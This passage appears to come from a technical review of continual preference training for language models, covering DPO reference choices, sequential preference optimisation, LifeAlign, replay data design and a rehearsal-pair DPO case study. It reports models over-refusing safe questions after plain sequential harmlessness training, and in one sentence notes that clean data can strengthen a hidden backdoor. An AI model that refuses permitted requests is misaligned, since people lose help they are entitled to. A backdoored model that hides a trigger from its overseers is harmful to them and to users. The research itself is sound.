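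Errors in the labels can also build up. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds of DPO on Llama 3.2 3B, each with fresh responses and the previous round's model as the reference. With 10% of the labels deliberately reversed, the win rate against the SFT model rose from 56.8% to 61.5%, then fell to 59.7%. Without reversed labels, it kept rising, from 58.2% to 63.9%. When they instead used a weighted average of earlier checkpoints as the reference, the final win rate with reversed labels was 68.4%.

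Evidence from coding tasks is less clear. In *Repeated post-training is not Self-improving*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran three DPO stages in a row on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, once with each of five methods for choosing the settings. In four of the five chains, the peak score was lower in the last stage than in the first. But in repeats with up to three random seeds, one method improved, two stayed level and two declined, with no reliable difference between any of the methods.

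Other work favours updating the reference model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a fixed reference as stable but potentially limiting, and *sDPO* (2024) reports better results with a preference-tuned reference than with the SFT model. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues replaced the reference with the current model every 32 steps within a single DPO run on Llama 3 8B. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.2% to 27.7%.

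In smaller models, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that a moving reference gave better answers at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and that its best results came at a larger divergence. They regard the larger divergence as harmless if quality improves. That is reasonable when only the new preference matters, but a team that also wants to keep older behaviour has to check whether the extra divergence has damaged it.

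When a model is trained on different preferences one after another, it makes sense to use the previous checkpoint as the reference for training and the original model as the baseline for evaluation, as Bhandari and colleagues did.

### Sequential preference optimisation

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, add the old preference to the new stage's loss without using any old pairs. Write φ₁ for the amount by which the first stage raised the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, and φ₂ for the same quantity in the current stage. Both refer to the new pairs. The loss is

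$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta \varphi_2 - \alpha \beta \varphi_1)\big]$$

The setting α controls how much the old preference counts. If the old and new preferences disagree about a pair, φ₁ is negative and the pair has less influence on training. With β = 0.1, α = 0.5 and φ₁ = −20, the pair's initial weight is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the two preferences agree, with φ₁ = 20, the initial weight is 0.73.

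Setting α to 0 gives ordinary DPO with the previous checkpoint as the reference, and setting it to −1 makes the original model the reference. In the ideal solution, the old reward has a weight of 1 + α. The earlier *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) also adds a margin for other objectives to the DPO loss, but computes it with reward models trained on data for those objectives.

Lou and colleagues tested their method on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights, with α = 0.1. They used PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, which have separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and added refusals that were harmless but unhelpful to sharpen the conflict between the two. They trained the models on helpfulness first, then harmlessness, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. On HH-RLHF questions, their 7-billion-weight model beat the one trained with plain sequential DPO in 81.5% of helpfulness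 comparisons but only 41.9% of harmlessness comparisons, because it had kept more of the earlier preference at the expense of learning the later one. Raising α shifted the balance further towards helpfulness.

The method also prevented excessive refusals. Over five passes of harmlessness training, models trained with plain sequential DPO refused between 30.5% and 62.5% of 200 safe questions, while those trained with the new method refused none. The added refusals made this an unusually hard test for plain DPO. When Lou and colleagues instead trained on four HelpSteer2 attributes in turn, their method won only 55% to 58% of comparisons on the first three attributes and 49.4% on the last.

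Their results don't show whether the method beats ordinary mixing. It beat a single DPO run on a combined dataset, winning 87.3% of helpfulness and 57.7% of harmlessness comparisons for the smaller model, and 59.9% and 58.6% for the larger one. But each pair in the combined dataset had only one label, which prioritised harmlessness and was random when both responses were harmless. Helpfulness labels would have been most useful on those pairs. A fairer mixture would include the helpfulness pairs and the harmlessness pairs, each with their own labels.

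One result conflicts with the table above. On the original PKU-SafeRLHF data, with harmlessness trained first, the method beat plain sequential DPO in about 77% of harmlessness comparisons. This suggests that the plain version had lost harmlessness, yet Bhandari and colleagues found no such loss with the same training order on related data. The two studies used different models and measurements. Lou and colleagues judged answers that the models wrote, while Bhandari and colleagues scored fixed responses. A model can score a refusal above one particular unsafe answer and still write a different unsafe answer.

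### LifeAlign

In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use replay and add two safeguards. They keep a store of up to 3,000 old examples and mix it into the training data for each new task. After each task, they add a random 20% of that task's data to the store and discard the oldest examples if the store is full.

One safeguard is a modified DPO loss that puts less pressure on pairs the model has already learned. With *m* for the reward margin,

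$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FPO}} = -\big(1 - \sigma(m)\big)^2 \log \sigma(m)$$

The push on a pair is about 150 times weaker than in ordinary DPO at a margin of 3, and slightly stronger at −3. Li and colleagues describe the loss as nearly identical to DPO for pairs the model has yet to learn, but at a margin of 0 its push is 0.30, compared with 0.50 for DPO. The loss can leave old pairs largely alone only if the reference model predates the training on them, because otherwise their margins start again from zero. Li and colleagues define the reference as the unadapted model.

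The other safeguard acts on the weights after each task. It removes the smallest components of the new LoRA update, keeping 90% of its energy (the sum of squared singular values). It then splits the rest into a part that lies in the directions of earlier updates and a part perpendicular to them, halves the overlapping part, and adds both parts to the model. Li and colleagues treat the overlap as conflict, but this step also halves changes that reinforce an earlier update.

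They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on six datasets in turn, covering helpfulness, harmlessness, instruction following and truthfulness, and then scored it on all six:

| Training | Average final score |
|---|---|
| One dataset after another, no safeguard | 22.3 |
| The same with replay | 32.2 |
| LifeAlign | 37.7 |
| All six datasets together | 38.0 |

Replay alone recovered most of the loss. In a separate comparison, the score was 31.6 with neither safeguard. Adding the modified loss raised it to 34.5, and adding the weight step raised it to 36.2. LifeAlign beat replay by 5.5 points on Qwen, but by only 1.4 on a Mistral model and 1.8 on a Llama model.

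These scores may not measure forgetting caused by DPO. Every task began with SFT at 20 times the DPO learning rate, which could have caused much of the forgetting. Also, two of the three measures in the average count word overlap with a reference answer, which is a poor test of whether an answer is safe or helpful.

LifeAlign beat replay from a limited store of old examples, but it did not beat training on all the data at once. A team that still has all its old preference pairs, and the resources to train on them together with the new ones, can expect a similar result without LifeAlign.

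### Choosing the order and when to mix

Before training on a new preference, a team can check with little compute whether it fits the old one. The team scores the new pairs with the current checkpoint and the original model, then calculates the share of pairs for which the earlier training already shifted the model toward the preferred response. This share is the starting figure in the last column of the first table. In the two runs where it was above 80%, accuracy on the old preference also improved during the new stage. In the other six runs, the share was between 38% and 74%, and accuracy on the old preference fell in five of them.

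A high score is a reason to train on the new pairs alone and test the result. If the score is lower, mixing old pairs into the new stage is safer. The six-dataset experiment supports this, although nobody has shown that mixing would have prevented the losses on HH-RLHF. If the old pairs are no longer available, sequential preference optimisation can still be used, because it needs only the log-probabilities that earlier checkpoints assign to the new pairs.

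Mixing does not resolve a real conflict between preferences. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) points out that separate sets of helpfulness and safety pairs do not teach the model to satisfy both aims in one answer. The model can learn stock refusals from the safety pairs and become less helpful. Training on pairs whose chosen response is both safe and useful addresses this problem more directly. When the two aims still conflict, someone has to decide which takes priority. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) therefore treats continual alignment as a choice between values as well as a problem of forgetting.

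The order in which objectives are trained appears to matter less than how compatible they are. Across Bhandari and colleagues' four datasets, six of the eight objectives finished with higher accuracy when trained last, by at most 3.8 points. The two exceptions were both harmlessness objectives, so training harmlessness before helpfulness is a reasonable default. Lou and colleagues trained helpfulness first on their refusal-heavy data, because starting with harmlessness could make the model overfit to it and lose variety in its language.

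The evidence for the compatibility check and the default order comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, trained with LoRA and a single random seed. It also relies on scores for responses that the model did not write. Before using either, a team should have its own model answer prompts from both objectives and count how often it refuses safe requests and complies with unsafe ones.

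## Building replay data and choosing how much to use

A team that mixes old material into a new training stage has to decide where to get it, which loss to apply and how much to use. These choices interact, because the same replay text can protect a model under one loss and damage it under another.

### Where the data comes from

The most direct source of replay data is the data used in the model's earlier training stages. A team that trained the model can usually sample from that data, as OpenAI did when it mixed pre-training text into InstructGPT's RL stage. Teams that start from someone else's model usually can't, because publishers of open-weight models rarely release their pre-training data.

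The usual substitute for the original data is fresh samples from a similar source. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, call this distributional replay, because it repeats the same kind of data rather than the same examples. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B further, they replayed SlimPajama, a public text collection, in place of Llama's pre-training data. Meta has not released that data, so nobody outside the company can check how closely the two match.

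A language model can also write its own replay data, since pre-training teaches it to imitate its training text. Marek and colleagues tested this on a tiny model with 2 million weights, which learned four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. Without replay, accuracy on the old tasks collapsed with each new one. When they froze a copy of the model before each task and mixed examples sampled from that copy into the training data, the model kept all its earlier skills without any stored examples from old tasks. In their larger mathematics experiment, self-generated text prevented forgetting as well as real pre-training text.

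Chat models are harder to sample from because developers typically train them only on the assistant's side of a conversation, so they may not be able to write realistic user questions. Marek and colleagues avoided this problem by prompting Llama 3.2 1B Instruct with only the token that marks the beginning of a text. The model produced text like its pre-training data, including the start of a paper about a randomised trial, an essay on the origins of Cinderella and a Python program.

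That method recovers ordinary documents, but recovering conversations, refusals and tool calls requires prompts. Drayson took chat and instruction prompts from UltraChat, a public collection, and had the unmodified Nemotron model answer them. He collected answers with the model's reasoning mode on and off so that Jupiter-N would keep both modes. *Beyond Static Models* describes another approach, self-synthesised rehearsal, in which the model uses examples in its prompt to write new ones and then refines them.

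Self-generated replay answers record how the starting model behaved on old material. That target stays the same throughout the stage, so the answers don't go stale as the model changes. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that models still forgot when they trained on correct answers that the starting model had written before the stage began, but those answers were for the new task, where the aim is to change the model.

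### Next-token loss or a KL penalty

Marek and colleagues add a replay loss to the loss on the new data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{new}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{replay}}$$

The setting λ controls the strength of the replay. The experiments used the ordinary next-token loss as the new loss, but the formula works equally well with DPO's loss.

The simplest replay loss is also the next-token loss, which raises the log-probability of each replay text *x*:

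$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

The alternative is a KL penalty. At every position in the replay text, it compares the full next-token distribution of the model in training, π_θ, with that of the frozen starting model, π₀:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

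If the starting model wrote the replay text, the two losses agree in expectation. The KL divergence between the models over whole texts is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_0}\big[\log \pi_0(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_0}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

The first term depends only on the frozen model, so training can't change it. The second term, with its minus sign, is the next-token loss. The two losses therefore differ by a constant and have the same expected gradient.

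The KL penalty and the next-token loss still behave differently in a single batch. Suppose that at some point in a text both models give "Paris" a probability of 90% and "Lyon" 10%. The KL penalty is zero there and doesn't change the model. The next-token loss raises the score of whichever word the sampled text contains. In nine samples out of ten that word is "Paris", and the step raises its score with a strength of 0.1. In the tenth it is "Lyon", and the step lowers the score of "Paris" with a strength of 0.9. These changes cancel over many samples, but a small batch may contain too many samples of one word. Marek and colleagues attribute the slightly worse results of the next-token loss on self-generated text to this noise.

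The next-token loss and the KL penalty no longer agree when the text comes from another source. If a substitute text continues with "Marseille", the next-token loss trains the model to write "Marseille", while the KL penalty still trains it towards 90% "Paris" and 10% "Lyon". Sampling at a low temperature also makes them disagree, because it favours the most likely words. Almost every sample then continues with "Paris", so the next-token loss pushes its probability above 90%.

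The KL penalty and the next-token loss gave very different results when Marek and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They measured forgetting as the fall in average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge, and replayed either the model's own text or the public pre-training data of OLMo 3. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with both. The next-token loss on the OLMo 3 data caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model had to learn an unfamiliar body of text as well as Verilog.

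The KL penalty is therefore the safer choice for text that the model did not write. It needs the frozen model's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position, which is about 131,000 numbers per position for Nemotron. A team would normally keep the frozen model in memory to compute them, whereas plain DPO can avoid this by storing only two numbers per preference pair. The evidence that the KL penalty works better in chat models comes from one small model and three knowledge tests, none of which measures refusals, style or other languages.

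### Whose answers the replay data contains

Thede and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from training on Tülu 3, and their results were also mixed when they removed the general data from their legal mixture. These findings are a serious objection to the most common form of replay, which is adding a public instruction dataset without testing whether it helps.

One possible explanation is that the data came from the wrong distribution. Tülu 3 combines answers from many people and models, so it doesn't represent how any one model in the study used to behave. Training on it with the next-token loss teaches a model the length, layout and refusal habits of those answers. The Verilog experiment shows that such data can add to forgetting.

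Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights on eight tasks in turn, including summarising council meetings, completing Python code and simplifying German news. Each task had 5,000 examples. During each new task, they replayed prompts from earlier tasks, either with the stored correct answers or with the highest-scoring answers generated by the latest checkpoint.

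The results below are for Qwen 2.5 7B. The budget is a percentage of the number of new examples, and forgetting is the average number of points a task lost between the end of its own training and the end of the whole sequence.

| Replay budget | Forgetting, stored answers | Forgetting, model's own answers | Final accuracy, stored answers | Final accuracy, model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
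| 1% | 4.3 | 2.3 | 62.6 | 65.5 |
| 2% | 3.9 | 1.7 | 63.7 | 65.6 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 1.4 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 0.7 | 66.1 | 65.9 |

Without replay, forgetting was 13.9 points and final accuracy was 55.0%. Replaying the model's own answers reduced forgetting more than replaying stored answers at every budget, but by 10% the stored answers had caught up on final accuracy. The source of the answers therefore matters most when there is little replay data. The model's own answers also did better for Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B at 1%, the budget reported for all three models.

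Chen, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the on-policy distribution and not from the quality of the answers alone. Their control experiment complicates this, because replaying the model's lowest-scoring answers at a 10% budget raised forgetting to 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 for stored answers. Answers the model wrote itself can therefore still be poor replay data. However, the control tested only the worst answers. Marek and colleagues replayed unfiltered random samples successfully, so a filter may be unnecessary when the samples represent the model's ordinary behaviour.

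If there are no correct answers to score against, a team can rank the model's answers by their average log-probability per token. This worked about as well overall as using correct answers, with forgetting of 2.1 points at a 1% budget. But on one set of arithmetic problems, final accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 67.7% when correct answers were used, because the ranking kept wrong answers that the model was confident in.

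Distribution thus explains part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. Neither experiment measured refusals, verbosity or formatting, where much of the drift in CapTrack occurred. A decisive test would be to have each CapTrack model answer the Tülu 3 prompts, then fine-tune one copy with its own answers as replay data and another with the original answers, keeping everything else fixed.

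### Original and self-generated data together

Jupiter-N combines both kinds of replay, which was possible because Nvidia publishes Nemotron's training data:

| Replay data | Who or what produced it | Examples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and instruction answers | The unmodified Nemotron | 8,200 | 13.3 million |
| Reasoning traces | The unmodified Nemotron | 2,060 | 3.3 million |
| Instruction-following chats | Nvidia, for Nemotron's own post-training | 15,000 | 52.0 million |

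Together these make up 22% of the roughly 116,000 training examples. That matches the share Drayson calls on-policy, so his figure appears to include Nvidia's original data. The unmodified model wrote only about 11% of the examples, including 2,000 answers about Jupiter-N's name and origins.

Measured in tokens, the replay share is just under 10%, because the terminal-session transcripts average almost 20,000 tokens each. A replay percentage is therefore hard to interpret without its unit. The share in the actual run may have been higher, because the training sequences were only 2,048 tokens long and Drayson does not explain how he fitted the transcripts into them.

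Jupiter-N kept Nemotron's score of 90.2% on IFEval with reasoning on and gained about one point with reasoning off. On AgentHarm, a safety test for models that use tools, it completed slightly fewer harmful tasks than Nemotron (53.8% against 55.4% with reasoning on, and 73.4% against 78.6% with it off). These results are encouraging, but the evaluation compares the finished model only with the original Nemotron, not with a full-size version trained on the same data without the replay, so the small LoRA and low learning rate could also explain why so little changed.

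### The cost of a replay fraction

If a fraction ρ of the training steps goes to replay and the new data still gets all the steps it would have had, the run becomes 1/(1 − ρ) times as long. For a stage that needs 1,000 steps on new data:

| Replay fraction | Length of run | Total steps | Replay steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times | 1,053 | 53 |
| 25% | 1.33 times | 1,333 | 333 |
| 50% | 2 times | 2,000 | 1,000 |

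Kotha and Liang consider the extra computation acceptable, since computing power rarely limits fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues found that replay can even save time. In small models, it allowed a higher learning rate without the forgetting that a high rate usually causes, so the models reached the target loss sooner.

The fraction also fixes the weight of the replay loss if new and old examples share a batch and the loss is a plain average:

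$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{new}} + \rho\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{replay}}$$

Dividing by 1 − ρ shows that this corresponds to λ = ρ/(1 − ρ). A replay fraction of 5% gives a λ of about 0.05, and 50% gives 1. In their mathematics experiment, Marek and colleagues used λ = 10, which corresponds to a replay fraction of 91%. They didn't need that much replay text because they computed the two losses on separate batches, with replay batches a quarter of the size by default. They achieved near-total success with heavily weighted replay, so a plain 5% mix may not work as well.

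### Replay can help the new task too

Kotha and Liang found that replay can improve a model's performance on the new task. They pre-trained models with 150 million weights on general web text, then trained them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction data, with and without replay of web text. They measured the benefit as data efficiency, meaning how many times as much new data fine-tuning without replay would need to reach the same loss on the new task. With the best replay fraction, data efficiency was 1.87 for instruction following, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code.

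The benefit was largest when pre-training had included none of the target material. When the model had already seen three quarters of it during pre-training, replay no longer helped and sometimes hurt. A small new dataset is easy to memorise, and mixing in general text may limit memorisation. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) also found that a little replay could reduce overfitting and lower the loss on unseen examples of the new material.

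Kotha and Liang confirmed the effect in larger models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned to navigate websites from human demonstrations, and replaying public instruction data raised its accuracy by up to 4.5%. Replaying general text while training Llama 3.1 8B on Basque text raised its accuracy on a Basque reasoning test by 2%. These results give a team a reason to include replay even if it cares little about old skills. However, Kotha and Liang evaluated only the new tasks, so their results don't show that replaying a public dataset preserves old skills.

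### How small a share is enough

The lowest figure with broad support is 1%, from Bethune and colleagues. They trained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, on 12 kinds of text ranging from emails to scientific papers. They varied the amount of new text and replayed 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% pre-training data, for a total of 1,500 runs. They measured forgetting as the rise in the loss on pre-training text and found that a formula predicted it well:

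$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{after}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{b}}{\big((1 + B\rho)N\big)^{a}} + E$$

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens of new text. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. A larger model forgets less, and more new text causes more forgetting. Replay reduces forgetting as much as multiplying *N* by 1 + *B*ρ would.

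Replaying 1% is only a rule of thumb, because the constants vary between datasets. For a set of mathematics problems, *B* is 9,135 and *a* is 0.74, so replaying 1% shrinks the middle term to about 3.5% of its original size. For Wikipedia, *B* is 287 and *a* is 0.53, so 49% of the term remains. The remaining damage is still small, because Wikipedia resembles the pre-training text and causes less forgetting. The constant *E*, usually about 0.05, does not depend on the replay fraction.

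A steady loss on web text is also weak evidence that a chat model has kept its earlier capabilities. The eight-task experiment is more relevant because it measured accuracy in larger models. In that experiment, a 1% budget of stored answers removed about 70% of the forgetting, and a 10% budget removed about 90%. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) similarly found that a model kept a substantial amount of its factual knowledge with 10% replay.

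How much replay a model needs also depends on how strongly the new stage pulls it away from what it learned earlier. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) first trained a LoRA on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 579 of the model's own correct mathematics solutions and repeating each about eight times. The model then solved 95.4% of the test problems. Sheikh next trained the same LoRA on unrelated material, both without replay and with old solutions replacing two of every 32 examples (6.25%).

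In a gentle stage of 60 steps on everyday instructions, the model without replay lost 13.1 points more than a comparison model that had seen each of its solutions only once. With 6.25% replay, the difference was 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. At three times the learning rate, accuracy fell to 59.3% without replay and 91.5% with the same share of replay, which prevented 89% of the damage. When the new data consisted of puzzles with bare answers, which rewarded the model for skipping its reasoning, accuracy fell to 22.5% without replay and 55.8% with it, so the same share prevented 46% of the damage.

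A replay share of 5% to 10% is a reasonable start for a gentle stage, since it lengthens the run by only 5% to 11%. If the new data contradicts an old habit, the stage will probably need more replay or a lower learning rate. All of these experiments used next-token training, not DPO. DPO usually causes less forgetting than SFT, so it may need less replay, but that is a guess.

### When replay is not enough

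Replay can't add capacity to a model that has none to spare. Marek and colleagues pre-trained a tiny model close to its capacity, on 17,000 tokens per weight. Even with a KL penalty on self-generated text, it could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size pre-trained on only 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English. In related runs, a strong penalty stopped small or heavily trained models from reaching the target loss on Spanish within 100 passes through the data.

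Small models have less spare capacity than larger ones, and developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight. If more replay protects a small model's old skills but stops it learning the new one, the model may lack the capacity for both. If so, using a larger model is a better remedy than changing the data mix again.

Replay also doesn't directly protect behaviour that is missing from the replay data. The general data in Thede and colleagues' SFT mixture, for example, did not preserve Llama's multilingual skills. Self-generated data has the same weakness, because the model has to produce a behaviour before anyone can replay it. If each random sample has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in Welsh, a pool of 5,000 samples has a 61% chance of containing no Welsh.

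Random sampling is therefore a poor way to cover rare behaviours. A team should list the behaviours it wants to keep and collect prompts for each, including unsafe requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers. The list need not include every topic, because many topics depend on the same behaviour. Sheikh's damaged model had stopped reasoning through its answers, and it recovered almost all its mathematical accuracy after 20 steps of training on reasoned answers to general prompts that contained almost no mathematics.

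A small replay pool can also cause problems if the model sees the same texts too often. Bethune and colleagues limited the pool to between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens. A small pool was enough in short runs, but in long runs the model began to memorise it, and the loss on other pre-training text rose. Sheikh's results are consistent with this. The model's mathematical skill was fragile when it had seen the same solutions about eight times, but not when it saw a new solution each time. A stage with 50,000 new examples and a replay fraction of 10% needs about 5,600 replay examples for a single pass, which most teams can generate.

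A team also cannot rely on replay to dilute bad data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean examples similar to poisoned ones can strengthen a hidden backdoor.

### Selective replay

The methods described so far choose replay data before the training stage begins. Some RL methods choose it during training, usually to save time rather than to preserve earlier capabilities. Generating new attempts takes most of the training time, especially when the model has to search the web or use other tools, and reusing old attempts reduces how many new ones are needed. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (Park and Chang, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding which old attempts are still worth using in GRPO, an RL method that compares several answers to the same prompt.

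They store each group of answers with its scores and the log-probabilities that the model gave the tokens at the time. They then use two measures to decide whether to train on the group again. The first, headroom, estimates how much the model could still learn from the group. For a token in an answer that scored above the group's average, headroom is 1 minus the token's probability. For a token in a below-average answer, it is the probability itself. The model therefore has little left to learn from a good answer whose tokens already have a probability of 0.95, but a lot to learn from a bad answer with the same probabilities.

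Drift measures how far the model has moved since it wrote the group. With *T* for the number of tokens in the group and π_gen for the model that generated it,

$$\mathrm{Drift} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_t \big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{now}}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{gen}}(y_t)\big)^2$$

where each probability depends on the prompt and the preceding tokens. Squaring prevents opposite changes from cancelling. If one token's log-probability has risen by 0.5 and another's has fallen by 0.5, the average change is zero but the drift is 0.25.

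At each step, the method sorts the stored groups by headroom and works down the list. It recomputes each group's drift and admits the group only if the drift is below a threshold, stopping when the replay quota is full. The newly generated answers stay in the batch.

In mathematics, replay with this selection scored higher on average than both unselective replay and training with more new answers. In web search, its average score was almost the same as that of unselective replay (0.358 against 0.355), but its average best score from 32 attempts was higher (0.488 against 0.462). Park and Chang tested the skills the training targeted and did not set out to prevent forgetting.

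The drift measure could be useful in DPO when the model generates its own preference pairs. These pairs become less on-policy as training continues, and rising drift would show when to generate new ones. The team would have to store log-probabilities for individual tokens, because changes in individual tokens can cancel out in the totals DPO uses. Headroom would be less useful, since DPO already gives less weight to pairs with large margins.

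Park and Chang's drift threshold would be counterproductive for replay meant to protect old behaviour, because it would exclude examples of the behaviour the model is losing. If the starting model wrote a refusal whose probability has since fallen sharply, the threshold would exclude that refusal as out of date. GRPO has a reason to exclude it, because its update multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and that ratio becomes unreliable when the new and old models differ greatly. Neither DPO nor a KL penalty on replay text uses this multiplier.

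A team that wants to retain old behaviour could therefore reverse the rule and replay samples more often the more they have drifted. Park and Chang did not test this, but DPO does something similar when the replay consists of preference pairs on earlier skills, like the rehearsal pairs in *Thomson*. DPO gives more weight to pairs whose margin has fallen, so the pairs that the new stage has damaged most get the strongest correction.

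## A DPO run with rehearsal pairs, step by step

Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London documented a full-scale DPO run with rehearsal pairs in *Thomson*, published in August 2026. They adapted open Qwen models for legal, tax and news work. The larger of their two models started as Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion weights.

That model had already changed a good deal by the time the main DPO stages began. To alter its political values, the developers edited its weights directly and ran a short round of DPO, which produced a model called Snowdon. They then trained Snowdon on 200 billion tokens, about a third of them general replay text, and averaged the result with the earlier weights to recover lost skills. The DPO stages that followed took just over 1% of the computing time:

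| Stage | Purpose | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Value re-alignment | Change answers on contested political topics | 210 |
| Mid-training | Add knowledge from company documents | 36,337 |
| First DPO stage | Broad preferences, with rehearsal pairs | 397 |
| Second DPO stage | Long research tasks | 605 |
| RL, two stages | Practise whole tasks | 50,504 |

### Why there was no separate SFT stage

The developers dropped SFT because it damaged general ability, but they give no figures for the damage. They cite the CapTrack study, in which DPO caused far less forgetting than SFT. Three of the four people who wrote CapTrack also worked on Thomson, so the two projects are not independent evidence.

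They could also drop the separate supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage because the mid-training data already included instruction-style examples and company documents rewritten as tasks with answers. They added an SFT term to the DPO loss to provide whatever imitation learning was still needed.

DPO also prepared the model for RL. Some behaviours, such as how the model gives its name or formats a citation, are easy to show in a preference pair but slow to discover by trial and error.

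### How the developers made a rehearsal pair

The rehearsal pairs were meant to strengthen skills that the value edit and mid-training had weakened, so they served as repair as well as protection. The prompts came from public Nvidia datasets for training its Nemotron models, and covered mathematics, safety, science, instruction following and multilingual tasks. For each prompt, the developers followed the same procedure:

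1. Each model in a pool of open-weight models writes one response.
2. A judge model compares the responses two at a time, using criteria for the subject and the dataset's original answer as a guide.
3. The response that wins the most comparisons becomes the chosen one.
4. The runner-up becomes the rejected one, unless the model in training finished third or lower. In that case, its own response is the rejected one.

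The judge never comes from the same family as a model in the pool, because a judge may favour responses that resemble its own.

Suppose five models, including the one in training, answer a chemistry question, and the judge makes all ten pairwise comparisons. If the model in training finishes second or lower, its answer is rejected in favour of the winner's. If it finishes first, its answer is the chosen one. So whenever the model in training takes part, one of the two responses is its own.

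This rule avoids some of the DPO problems described earlier. The rejected response is usually one the model would write, so training doesn't focus on lowering the probability of already unlikely text, which Ren and Sutherland warn about. Using a low-ranked answer instead of the runner-up also tends to make the two responses more different, which should reduce the displacement that Razin and colleagues found in near-identical pairs.

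However, these pairs are replay only in a loose sense, because the prompts resemble earlier training material but most of the chosen responses probably come from other models. Those responses can teach the model to solve an equation correctly, but not to write the solution as the original Qwen model did. A pair reinforces the model's existing behaviour only when the chosen response is the model's own.

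There is some evidence that a varied pool helps. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compared DPO data from single pairs of generator models with data from many such pairs. The average gain across seven benchmarks was 0.55% for the single pairs and 1.45% for the largest pool. Much of the difference came from one benchmark, where the gain rose from 2.30% to 6.36%.

The first-stage mixture also contained pairs based on company documents. The developers generated questions answerable from a particular document, collected several answers and had a judge with access to the document choose between them. For some answers, the model in training wrote the reasoning itself while a critic that could see the document gave it one hint at a time. This kept the reasoning close to what the model would normally write.

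### The loss and its SFT weights

Both DPO stages add an SFT term to the length-normalised DPO loss. With *m* for the reward margin, computed from each response's average change in log-probability per token, the loss for a pair from collection *k* is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m) - \frac{\alpha_k}{|y_c|} \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$$

The last part, the SFT term, counters likelihood displacement. Its weight, α, differs from one collection to another.

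Collections with strict factual answers or a fixed output format get a high weight, because the chosen response is the one the model should imitate. Collections about style, helpfulness or refusing malicious requests get a low weight or none. A request for a polite email, for example, has many good answers, and a high weight would train the model to copy one of them.

A high SFT weight can make DPO behave much like SFT. With β = 5 and α = 1, values the developers tried during value re-alignment, the preference part of the loss initially pushes the chosen response up with a strength of 2.5. The SFT term adds 1, which is 29% of the total push. Once the pair reaches a margin of 3, the preference part has shrunk to 0.24 while the SFT term is still 1, or 81% of the total. A collection with a high SFT weight therefore needs chosen responses that are safe to imitate, especially if other models wrote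 them.

The low weight for refusals is questionable for a team worried about forgetting. Razin and colleagues found that DPO on pairs of similar refusals made models refuse far less often, and that adding an SFT term prevented this. The developers saw no such drop, perhaps because the responses in their pairs differed more. A team whose pairs often contain two refusals has good reason for a higher weight.

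### Searching for the mixture

The developers then had to decide how much of each collection to use. With ten collections and shares in steps of 10%, there are already 92,378 possible mixtures. Testing each one requires a training run, after which the model completes many tasks and a judge grades its answers.

They adapted a search method called ADMIRE-BayesOpt, which uses results from a small model to guide the search for a large model's data mixture. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score of an untried mixture and how uncertain that prediction is. According to *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), the Gaussian process relates performance jointly to the mixture and the model size. A result is therefore most informative about similar mixtures on models of similar size.

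The search began on the small model, with random mixtures centred on one the developers had designed by hand. Next, the method selected both the mixture and the model size for each new trial, based on the predicted score, the uncertainty and the compute required. The final phase used only the full-size model and refined the most promising mixtures.
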